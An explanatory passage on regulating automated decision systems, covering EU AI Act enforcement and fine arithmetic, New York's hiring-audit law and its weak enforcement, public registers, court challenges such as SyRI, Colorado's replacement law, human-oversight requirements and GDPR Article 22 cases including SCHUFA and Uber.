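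An audit is an examination of the system by someone who did not build it. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. For credit scoring, the AI Act relies on the provider's own checks, followed by monitoring and possible inspection, and doesn't require regular outside audits.

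Once the bank starts using the model, the provider must collect and analyse data on how well it performs. The bank must follow the instructions, watch for problems and keep the logs. The provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, such as a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

Monitoring has the same gap as the test before launch, because the bank sees only whether approved borrowers repay. It might therefore notice that the model is too lenient but never that it is too strict. One solution is to approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and see whether they repay. The bank would probably lose money on some of these loans, and the Act doesn't require it to make them.

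An inspector can look for faults that the companies missed or did not disclose. The bank's inspector normally comes from the national authority that supervises its finances, while another authority may be responsible for the software company. The inspector can ask for the documentation and test data, repeat the bias calculation and compare it with the bank's records. If the software company tested the model with a cut-off of 600 points but the bank refuses anyone below 650, the inspector may learn little about the bank's decisions from the original figures, even if they are correct. Authorities can also demand the source code if the documents and tests are inconclusive.

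Other public bodies, such as an equality body investigating discrimination, can obtain the same evidence through the authority that enforces the Act. This is useful because a financial supervisor may know much less about discrimination than about bad loans.

The AI Office supervises some systems itself, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, though not a bank's own credit-scoring system. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. With these powers, they can compare what a company wrote with what it did, if they have enough time and expertise.

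### When a fine deters

Inspections and fines also influence companies that nobody has inspected yet. In the simplest model, a firm cares only about money and compares the cost of complying with the fine it can expect if it doesn't. Let p be the chance of a penalty, F the size of the penalty and C the cost of complying. The firm complies when:

p × F > C

If compliance costs a firm €200,000 and the fine for a breach is €5 million, complying is cheaper only if the chance of a fine exceeds 4%. Suppose an authority inspects 10% of firms, detects half of the breaches at those firms, and fines half of the firms it catches. A firm that breaks the rules then has a 2.5% chance of a fine, and its expected fine is €125,000. Doubling the number of inspections would raise that to €250,000, enough to make compliance cheaper. Without more inspections, the fine would have to exceed €8 million to have the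 same effect.

For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the AI Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is whichever is lower. The Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger companies, called "small mid-caps". For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fell from €15 million to €3 million. If complying would cost that company €200,000, it would now save money by complying only if the chance of a maximum fine exceeded 6.7%, compared with 1.3% before.

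The problem is worse for the smallest firms. A firm with a turnover of €5 million can be fined at most €150,000 for these breaches, so if it faced the same compliance cost, it would save money by breaking the law even if it were certain to pay the full fine. The lower limit is there for a good reason, since a €15 million fine would destroy the firm, but a small firm's credit model can refuse as many people as a large one's.

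Besides fining a company caught breaking the rules, authorities can order its system off the market, and the bank may find another supplier. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores its orders. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 million, the maximum is about €13,700 a day, so after 15 days the penalties would exceed the €200,000 cost of complying. Daily penalties make it expensive to keep breaking the rules after an investigation, but they don't make an investigation more likely.

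Many firms obey the law without doing this calculation, because their staff think they should or they want customers to trust them. The condition is most useful for checking whether a law gives other firms a reason to comply.

### Matching duties to risk

The AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk because of its purpose. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal Treasury Board issued in 2019, grades each system separately. The directive binds federal departments rather than private companies, so it would cover a federal benefits office but not the bank.

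Before launching a system, a Canadian department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The questions cover matters such as the kind of decision, the data and the effects on people's rights, health and finances. The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four impact levels. Effects at level I are small, brief and reversible, while those at level IV are very serious and irreversible.

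The duties increase with the level. A department must get outside expert review for systems at level II and above, and the Treasury Board's approval for those at level IV. Requirements for explanations, staff training and human involvement also become stricter. The department must publish its assessment, so outsiders can see how it reached the score.

Good safeguards can lower a system's impact level. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, the questionnaire deducts 15% from the system's impact score. A system that scores 55% would start at level III, which covers 51% to 75%, and the deduction would move it to level II. This rewards careful preparation, but it also gives officials a reason to overstate their safeguards.

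The questionnaire also depends on how officials judge harm. For example, they could call a wrongly refused benefit reversible because the office can pay the arrears later, and ignore the harm done by the delay.

Krafft, Zweig and König, in *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, propose grading decision systems by how much harm a bad decision could do and how far the system could depart from what the affected person can legitimately expect. They call such a departure "agency loss", a term that comes from economic theory about people who rely on others to act for them and does not refer to human agency. Agency loss can be greater when people can't switch to another service or judge the results for themselves, when the system is complex enough to behave unpredictably, and when no person checks its decisions. Potential harm and potential agency loss together place a system in one of five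 classes.

| Class | What regulators would require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or nothing, because customers can judge the result and switch | Choosing clothes for a customer who can return them |
| 1 | Basic information and tests of the system's inputs and outputs | Placing advertisements in a search engine |
| 2 | Proof that the system pursues acceptable objectives | Selecting job applicants |
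| 3 | A full audit of the data, design and decisions | Detecting breast cancer from scans |
| 4 | A ban | Possibly autonomous weapons that kill without oversight |

Under this scheme, two credit models with the same purpose could need different levels of scrutiny. A borrower who can compare ten independent lenders has some protection against a bad score. If all ten buy their scores from the same company, switching lenders won't help her, and regulators would have reason to examine that company's model more closely.

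The AI Act's list is more predictable, since the software company can look up "credit scoring" before it writes any code. Krafft and colleagues' approach fits individual cases better but needs regulators who can assess them. Krafft and colleagues deliberately avoid exact boundaries between the classes, because how much risk a society should accept depends partly on its values. A company would find it difficult to plan without fixed boundaries, so a workable law would probably need both a list and some room for judgement.

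### The case for regulation

Regulation can change every decision a system makes. In the benefits office, where successful appeals helped 48 people a year, repairing the faulty database field might prevent about 300 wrongful refusals. A compulsory test could lead to that repair before anyone complained, if the test found the fault and the office acted on it.

An inspector can also see patterns that are invisible in a single case. An applicant from the minority group in the credit example knows only that the bank refused her, and her file may contain a plausible reason, such as a short employment history. The difference between 9% and 15% appears only when somebody compares thousands of files, which most applicants have no right to see.

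Krafft and colleagues add that in most cases affected people can't reasonably be expected to check a system themselves. They lack the time and expertise, and some problems affect whole groups rather than individuals. There can be good reasons to keep parts of a system secret from the public, such as stopping people from gaming it, but an inspector can examine those parts in confidence. It makes sense for the organisation to pay for the tests, since it has the data and chose to use the system.

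Software is also easier to examine than people in one respect. An official may hide a prejudice or be unaware of it, but Krafft and colleagues point out that testers can check what objective a program pursues and whether it meets a chosen fairness requirement. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese makes a related argument in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Synergies and Safeguards* (2023). A government that relies on thousands of officials has to worry about whether each one follows the law, whereas it can design and test one automated system to apply the rules consistently.

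Coglianese thinks existing American administrative law can handle many of the issues raised by agencies' use of algorithms. An inspector who penalises a food company for storing food at the wrong temperature needn't explain how a thermometer works, only show that it is accurate. Similarly, he argues, an agency could explain in general terms what its algorithm is for and show that it has validated the results, at least by comparing them with those of the current process.

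The comparison works best when people agree on what the system should measure. Anyone can check a thermometer against another thermometer, but the labels behind Smart Check recorded only what officials had concluded. Krafft and colleagues similarly acknowledge that an audit can show whether a system meets a standard, but not whether the standard is right. Regulators may need to ask affected people and elected politicians to decide that.

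### Objections to regulation

Critics often complain that rules arrive too late. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so borrowers will have waited more than six and a half years for its high-risk duties, and a model launched before those duties apply may stay exempt. Supporters can reply that duties to test and monitor don't depend on a particular technology, and that older laws apply in the meantime. Lawmakers can also act quickly. They adopted the Omnibus, which among other things delayed the high-risk duties, less than eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025.

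Duties that last through changes in technology are usually vague. A company that has to achieve "appropriate" accuracy may not know whether 85% is enough, and an inspector may find it hard to prove that it isn't. A fixed number in the law would be worse, since the same error rate could be acceptable for a small overdraft and alarming for a cancer test. Standards can supply the missing detail for each use, but only after they are written.

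Lawmakers sometimes make duties vague on purpose. The AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI systems sensibly. To reduce the burden on smaller companies, the European Union weakened this to a duty to support the development of AI literacy, with no guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A bank could therefore comply by offering a course even if its reviewers still didn't understand the system's scores.

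Standards are also vulnerable to regulatory capture, because the people who know most about credit models often work for companies that sell them. If these people dominate the standards committees, they may write rules that suit their employers' existing products. The EU helps consumer groups and trade unions take part, but they can rarely send as many experts. The risk of capture is a good reason to open up the committees and give inspectors independent expertise, but a weaker reason to abandon regulation, since each company would then write its own rules alone.

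Even well-written rules can lead a company to produce good paperwork and change little else, because convincing documents can be a cheaper way to reduce the risk of a fine than proper compliance. Suppose proper compliance costs €200,000, while €50,000 buys documents that look convincing and cut the chance of a €5 million fine from 10% to 1%. Including the remaining risk of a fine, the documents have an expected cost of €100,000, half the cost of proper compliance.

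| Firm's choice | Spending | Expected fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rules | €0 | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Produce convincing paperwork | €50,000 | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| Comply properly | €200,000 | €0 | €200,000 |

A firm that counts only money will choose the paperwork. Raising the chance of catching firms that ignore the rules won't change this, because the firm no longer ignores them. For firms whose documents look good, the authority has to raise the chance of being caught to more than 3%. Inspectors are more likely to catch these firms if they repeat tests on live data than if they only read the file.

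Proper tests cost money, and small lenders pay more per applicant. If compliance costs €200,000 per model, a model that scores a million applicants costs 20 cents per applicant. A small lender that builds its own model for 5,000 applicants would pay €40 each, and might give up or buy the model that everyone else uses. Regulation can therefore strengthen the largest suppliers, and a fault in their model would then harm more people.

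The European Union now lets small firms and small mid-caps provide simplified technical documentation, which should help them. Simplifying the documents is safer than simplifying the tests, because an applicant refused by a small lender needs the loan as much as one refused by a large bank.

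## What regulation has achieved so far

Few rules written for automated decision systems have a track record, partly because lawmakers keep postponing them. The EU moved its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and Colorado replaced its law before the original took effect. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the best-studied exception. It has led some employers to publish bias audits and a few to stop using automated hiring tools, but nobody has shown that it made hiring fairer. Legal challenges have had clearer results. They have ended whole systems, though only a few systems at a time.

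### What New York's hiring law requires

Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. An independent auditor must test the tool for racial and sex bias every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it will use the tool, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The notice must also explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example for a disabled applicant.

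The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule". Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing that figure, although the employer may be breaking other discrimination laws.

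The idea was that applicants would avoid biased tools and employers would choose fairer ones for fear of losing applicants or being sued. This can only work if people see the results.

### Searching 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the documents as job seekers might. In October and November 2023, they searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked everything the students found and asked employers whether the search had missed anything.

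| Employers | Number searched | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Some of the roughly 95% of these employers that appeared to be breaking the law may not have used an automated tool at all, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Two employers could therefore buy the same software and have different duties, depending on how much weight their recruiters give its score, which outsiders can't see.

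A missing notice is even weaker evidence of a breach, because employers may send the notice by email or post. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would never have received it. Still, some employers may have ignored the law, or paid for an audit and then hidden the results. Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but can't tell how many of the rest are in breach, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

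Most of the employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old. Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 116 audits, but these still covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The documents that did exist were of little use to applicants. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. None of the audit reports they found explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Applicants also couldn't compare the tool with the employer's human recruiters, because no law requires employers to publish the recruiters' impact ratios.

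### What a good ratio can hide

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those audit reports were below 0.8. Most of the tools may have been fair, but employers also had a reason not to publish bad results, since a low ratio could help someone sue. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Several auditors told them that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that, in their experience, many tools on the market had ratios below 0.8.

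Published ratios can also mislead because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 300 of 500 white applicants, or 60%, and 52 of the 100 Black applicants who stated their race. The impact ratio is 0.87. But if another 100 Black applicants left the question blank and the tool selected 36 of them, the true rate for Black applicants is 44% and the ratio is 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could often conceal a ratio below 0.8. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which in practice mostly removes Indigenous applicants.

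Adding different jobs together creates another problem. The following figures are illustrative.

| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 300 of 500 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Sales assistant | 250 of 500 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.91 |

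The combined figure looks acceptable, but the tool for the analyst job would fail the four-fifths test for Black applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in about 4 million real applications scored by the hiring software company pymetrics. Across all of them, the tools recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But among individual positions with enough data, 10.6% showed a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

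Local Law 144 allows employers that use the same supplier's model to pool their data for an audit, so an employer could publish a reassuring ratio that is a poor guide to bias in its own jobs. The pymetrics data reveal this weakness in how bias is measured, but they end in December 2022, before the law took effect, so they can't show whether the law reduced bias.

### Who checked the employers

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by waiting for complaints. The New York State Comptroller audited the first two years of enforcement and in December 2025 called the system "ineffective".

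The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline by phoning in questions and complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department that enforces Local Law 144. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The shortage of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

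The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as audit quality and the auditor's independence. The department hadn't followed its own procedures for these reviews or asked the city's technology office for help.

All 32 companies had already published something. An employer that published nothing was less likely to attract attention, even though it might have been hiding a worse result. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If compliance cost $50,000 a year, including the added risk of lawsuits, an employer that cared only about money would comply only if it thought the yearly chance of paying the maximum penalty was above 9%. For an employer that published nothing, the real chance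 may have been close to zero.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits, but declined to study why so few people complain or to create a process for finding violations without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt predict tougher enforcement, but they have an interest in doing so because they work for a firm that sells bias audits, and the department's refusals make their prediction less convincing.

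The department shows signs of change under a new commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that in September the department announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The department also won a $131.5 million settlement from DoorDash over delivery workers' pay. WilmerHale's review of the department's recent work mentions Local Law 144 but no penalty under it.

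The law changed some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using the tools altogether, even without enforcement. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it still used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. A biased tool can then reject fewer people, but whether discrimination falls depends on how fairly recruiters choose without it.

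### Registers and impact assessments

Public registers should make it easier to find out which systems exist, but governments have been slow to fill them. When the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 national public bodies about their use of AI in 2024, they reported 433 systems, of which only 5%, or about 22, were in the national Algorithm Register. Many of the others were experiments or tools for internal work, so the gap overstates how many systems that decide people's benefits were unregistered. Even so, the register gave the public a poor idea of what the government was using.

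By spring 2024, Canadian federal departments had published fewer than 20 impact assessments, while researchers at Western University had identified about 300 government uses of AI. The directive that requires these assessments applies only to systems that help make administrative decisions, which excludes much of the researchers' list. In November 2025 the government launched a separate AI register with more than 400 systems. The register gives outsiders a much better starting point, but listing a system takes far less work than assessing its effects.

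The UK government made its transparency standard compulsory for central departments in 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee noted that the public register contained only 33 records by January 2025. Some of the most important information reached the public through a freedom of information request instead. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used one to obtain an analysis by the Department for Work and Pensions, which had found that a model for detecting fraud in requests for benefit advances selected people unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

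New York City keeps a register of its own agencies' tools under a different law, Local Law 35. The city's annual report in March 2026 listed a record number of tools. But according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, so the increase could reflect more tools, better reporting or both. An outside body could check a register against contracts and budgets, or ask each organisation directly, as the Dutch auditors did.

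It is harder to tell whether an impact assessment improved a system. The published form contains the officials' final answers, so a department that rejected a harmful design halfway through may publish much the same form as one that never considered any changes. Departments could show the difference by publishing what they changed because of the assessment and which systems they abandoned.

### When legal challenges stopped a system

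The Hague District Court ended SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, in February 2020. It based its ruling on the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

The court accepted that preventing fraud was a good reason to process personal data, but objected to how the law balanced that aim against people's privacy. SyRI could combine many kinds of data, including work, tax, housing, education and debt records, but the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators. The court therefore could not check how the system worked or rule out discrimination. This mattered because the government had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, where it could reinforce prejudice against residents.

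The law also did not require officials to tell people that the system had processed their data, or require an independent body to approve each project in advance. The court concluded that the law was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify such a serious intrusion, and it did not need to find that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone.

The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. This is much stronger evidence that regulation has an effect than a published audit is, because the system had been lawful under Dutch legislation until the court ruled. But the ruling didn't prevent officials from building other fraud models. Amsterdam went on developing Smart Check for more than three years afterward.

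A legal challenge can work without a ruling. The British Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applications into green, amber and red, partly by nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the campaign group Foxglove took legal action, and in August 2020, before the case reached a hearing, the department agreed to stop using the tool. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an American federal case, brought under general discrimination law, over software that automatically rejected older applicants.

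These cases had some advantages over the system in New York. The organisations bringing them had lawyers, and they challenged the use of the system itself, so publishing a table could not have resolved the challenge. SyRI and the visa tool also each had a single government operator, which could stop using the tool everywhere at once. Regulators who want similar results from thousands of employers first need a way to find the harmful systems.

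### Colorado's changing law

In May 2024, Colorado's governor signed one of the first broad American laws on AI. It would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination when they used high-risk systems in areas such as employment, lending and housing. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, lawmakers delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026 amid criticism from industry, and the law also faced a federal lawsuit. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The original law never took effect, so it provides no evidence about whether a duty to prevent discrimination works.

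The replacement, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026), companies must tell people when an automated system will be involved in an important decision. If the result is unfavourable, they must explain the system's role within 30 days. People can also ask the company to correct wrong data and to have a person review the decision.

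Colorado's new law is narrower than the one it replaced, but not weaker in every respect. It no longer exempts small businesses, and it allows fines of up to $20,000 per violation. It also covers more uses of a tool than New York's Local Law 144, which an employer may avoid by giving a score no more weight than other factors. Colorado's law applies if the score is more than a trivial factor and influences the outcome. Employers will still decide at first whether a score meets that test, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

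The rules were still in draft in late October 2026. The attorney general published a draft in August and a revised version on 6 October, and held a public hearing on 26 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The attorney general had said that enforcement would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber points out that this promise isn't binding and doesn't define those violations. It also wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the duty to comply.

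The Chamber's concern about planning is reasonable, since companies may get the final rules only shortly before the start date. But delaying the duties by another year would also delay applicants' use of their new rights. EPIC, a privacy group, joined other consumer organisations in asking for stronger rules. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that a federal lawsuit by the AI company xAI is pending, so the law could still change or be stopped altogether.

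### Telling compliance from effect

A rule could produce documents and still leave applicants no better off. Suppose five employers publish impact ratios of 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, an average of 0.8. The next year, the two with the lowest ratios stop publishing. The average rises to 0.9, although no employer has changed its tool or treated applicants more fairly. Tracking published ratios is therefore a bad way to judge Local Law 144.

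Researchers would learn more from what happens to applicants, including those at employers that publish nothing. They could send out matched fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race, as economists have long done to measure discrimination, and compare New York with similar cities before and after the law. The estimate would be:

effect of the law = change in New York's gap − change in the other cities' gap

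Suppose the gap between white and Black applicants' interview rates falls from 6 percentage points to 4 in New York and from 6 to 5 in other cities. One point of New York's 2-point fall probably reflects a wider trend, so the law reduced the gap by about 1 point. This assumes that the gap would have fallen equally in all the cities without the law. If large employers respond to the New York law by changing their tools nationwide, the gap narrows in the other cities too, and the calculation understates the law's effect.

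This method would also show the effect of employers abandoning their tools. If recruiters were more biased than the software they replaced, the gap would widen even though fewer people faced an automated decision.

No causal study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether Local Law 144, or any of the registers and impact assessments described here, reduced harm. Gerchick and colleagues and Bommasani and colleagues show how audits can miss bias, while the Comptroller's work concerns enforcement. Wright and colleagues think the law may still have done some good by making employers record results and discuss whether they need the tools, effects that a search of websites would mostly miss.

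Environmental regulation shows that better evidence is possible. Duflo and co-authors (2013) changed how a random group of polluting factories in Gujarat, India, were audited. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as employers do under Local Law 144. For the random group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. A city could test the same change with hiring tools by assigning auditors to a random group of employers and comparing what happens to applicants.

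Colorado can still collect useful evidence. If the state starts recording before January 2027 how often companies refuse different groups of applicants, researchers will have a baseline. The state could then inspect a random sample of companies, including those that claim the law doesn't apply to them, to learn how many comply and whether inspections change their decisions.

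## Laws that require a human in the decision

Some laws regulate automated decisions by requiring a person to take part in them. The effect of such a law depends largely on how much it requires that person to do. The benefits office could comply with a ban on fully automated refusals by hiring caseworkers to study all 3,000 refusals, or by hiring one caseworker to confirm them all without studying them.

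### Three ways to write the duty

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world and sorts them by their central requirement. All of them call for "human oversight" of government algorithms, by which Green means a person's judgement on a specific output.

| Requirement | Laws and bills | Official guidance | Papers on American risk scores | Total |
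|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Human discretion | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| "Meaningful" human input | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

Most laws that limit "solely" automated decisions follow the GDPR. Kenya and Argentina prohibit such decisions by default, while Brazil allows them but gives the people affected certain protections. Twelve of these laws explicitly let an affected person ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

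Some policies require that a person be free to depart from an automated system's output. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when the likely impact is high. The company behind COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested, told courts and prisons to encourage staff to override the score when their professional judgement differed. Most of these documents allow reviewers to disagree with the output, but a reviewer who never does still complies.

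Policies that require "meaningful" input are meant to prevent rubber-stamping. Washington State, for instance, requires "meaningful human review" of important government decisions that use facial recognition. Green found no precise definition of "meaningful" in any of the seven documents, but they broadly agree that a reviewer must understand how the system works, have the competence and authority to disagree with it, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output.

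The totals are a poor guide to how common each approach is worldwide. Green found the documents through searches, news stories and academic papers, and deliberately added material on controversial American risk scores. That material accounts for 10 of the 14 documents on discretion.

### Green's two objections

Green first objects that reviewers can't do the job these policies give them. He cites research in which people, including experts, followed bad advice and rejected good advice. Training reduced automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. He also cites Bainbridge's point that it is ironic to have operators check machines that outperform them, and says judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

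The evidence on reviewers is more mixed than Green suggests. The bail study described earlier supports him, but the child protection trial, published four years after his article, is more encouraging. Green calls the potential of better-designed review an open question, and thinks it may help to ask reviewers for a provisional decision before they see the system's output. His objection is strongest against a law that assumes any reviewer is adequate, and much weaker against one that requires evidence about an office's own reviewers.

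His second objection is that a duty to include a human makes bad systems look acceptable. His main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required the score to come with a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

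Green sees a contradiction here. If a score can't change the sentence, judges have no reason to consult it, and if it can, the court's worries about its accuracy still apply. A defender of the ruling could reply that a score, like many other facts, may tip a close case without determining the outcome on its own. This reply makes the ruling more coherent, but the score is still no more accurate. Judges can learn from the warnings that some scores are wrong, but not which ones.

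Human review can also shift blame to the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose the system were more responsible, and he wants public bodies to justify using a system before they appoint anyone to review its outputs.

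In these cases, officials used human review to defend questionable systems. They might have kept the systems even if the law had not offered that defence, so the harm done by the duty itself is harder to establish.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR is the best-known limit on solely automated decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has objected.

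There must first be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court reads it broadly enough to include some scores.

The decision must also rest solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or likely behaviour). Guidance on the GDPR from European data protection authorities requires human involvement to be more than "a token gesture", so a decision is not exempt just because a person took some part in it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

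Finally, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, so a bad film recommendation would not qualify. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by ending a benefit. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

Article 22 has three exceptions.

| Exception | What it requires | Safeguards |
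|---|---|---|
| Contract | The automated decision is necessary to make or carry out a contract with the person | At least human intervention, a chance to give their side and a way to contest the decision |
| Law | EU or national law authorises the decision | Suitable measures, which that law must set out |
| Consent | The person explicitly agrees | The same minimum as for a contract |

The contract exception applies only if the automated decision is "necessary", a strict test that a lender can't meet merely by showing that software is cheaper than staff. To use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, in such a decision, an organisation also needs either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must have safeguards in either case.

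The benefits office would most likely need a law that authorises its system. Having a caseworker study the refusals would solve only part of the problem, because Article 22 also covers favourable decisions. The 7,000 automatic approvals have legal effects too, although the people who receive them are unlikely to complain.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 is harder to apply when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a lender refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. When the applicant asked about the data behind the score, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weightings secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

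If the courts had accepted this argument, the applicant could have had nobody to question. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but claimed not to have decided anything, and the lender that made the decision did not know the calculation.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice warned that a narrower reading would let companies avoid the law by dividing the process between them.

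Suppose two banks buy scores from the same agency. Bank A refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants. Bank B's staff check each applicant's income and debts, and refuse 60 of every 100. Bank A clearly draws strongly on the score, but Bank B may not, and the Court set no percentage as a threshold. The same calculation can therefore be an automated decision when one bank uses it and not when another does, so the agency needs to know how its customers use the scores.

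*SCHUFA* also bears on reviewers employed by the organisation that runs the system. If a score counts as the decision when a bank draws strongly on it, the same is presumably true when an employee does. But the case involved two separate companies, and the Court did not say how often an employee must disagree with a score before the law treats the decision as human.

### The Uber case

The largest fine under Article 22 began with drivers who suspected that software had barred them from working. Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* describes the case of Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber near Lille from 2015 to 2019. He asked Uber for his data and says it refused or sent only part of it. After he helped organise protests in 2019, Uber disconnected him without an explanation. He believed that an algorithm had made the decision and went to the French data protection authority, the CNIL.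 The Geneva association PersonalData.IO helped drivers obtain their data and work out how the platform operated.

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, filed a joint complaint against Uber with the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The complaint involved 171 drivers, according to the law firm Hunton. It covered the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of data outside the EU and its automatic disconnections, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch data protection authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and the CNIL worked with it throughout. The Dutch authority dealt with the issues in the complaint in separate decisions.

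| Date of decision | Fine | Main breach |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2023 | €10 million | Failing to inform drivers |
| 22 July 2024 | €290 million | Transferring personal data outside the EU |
| 17 August 2026 | €824,990,000 | Automated decisions about drivers' accounts |

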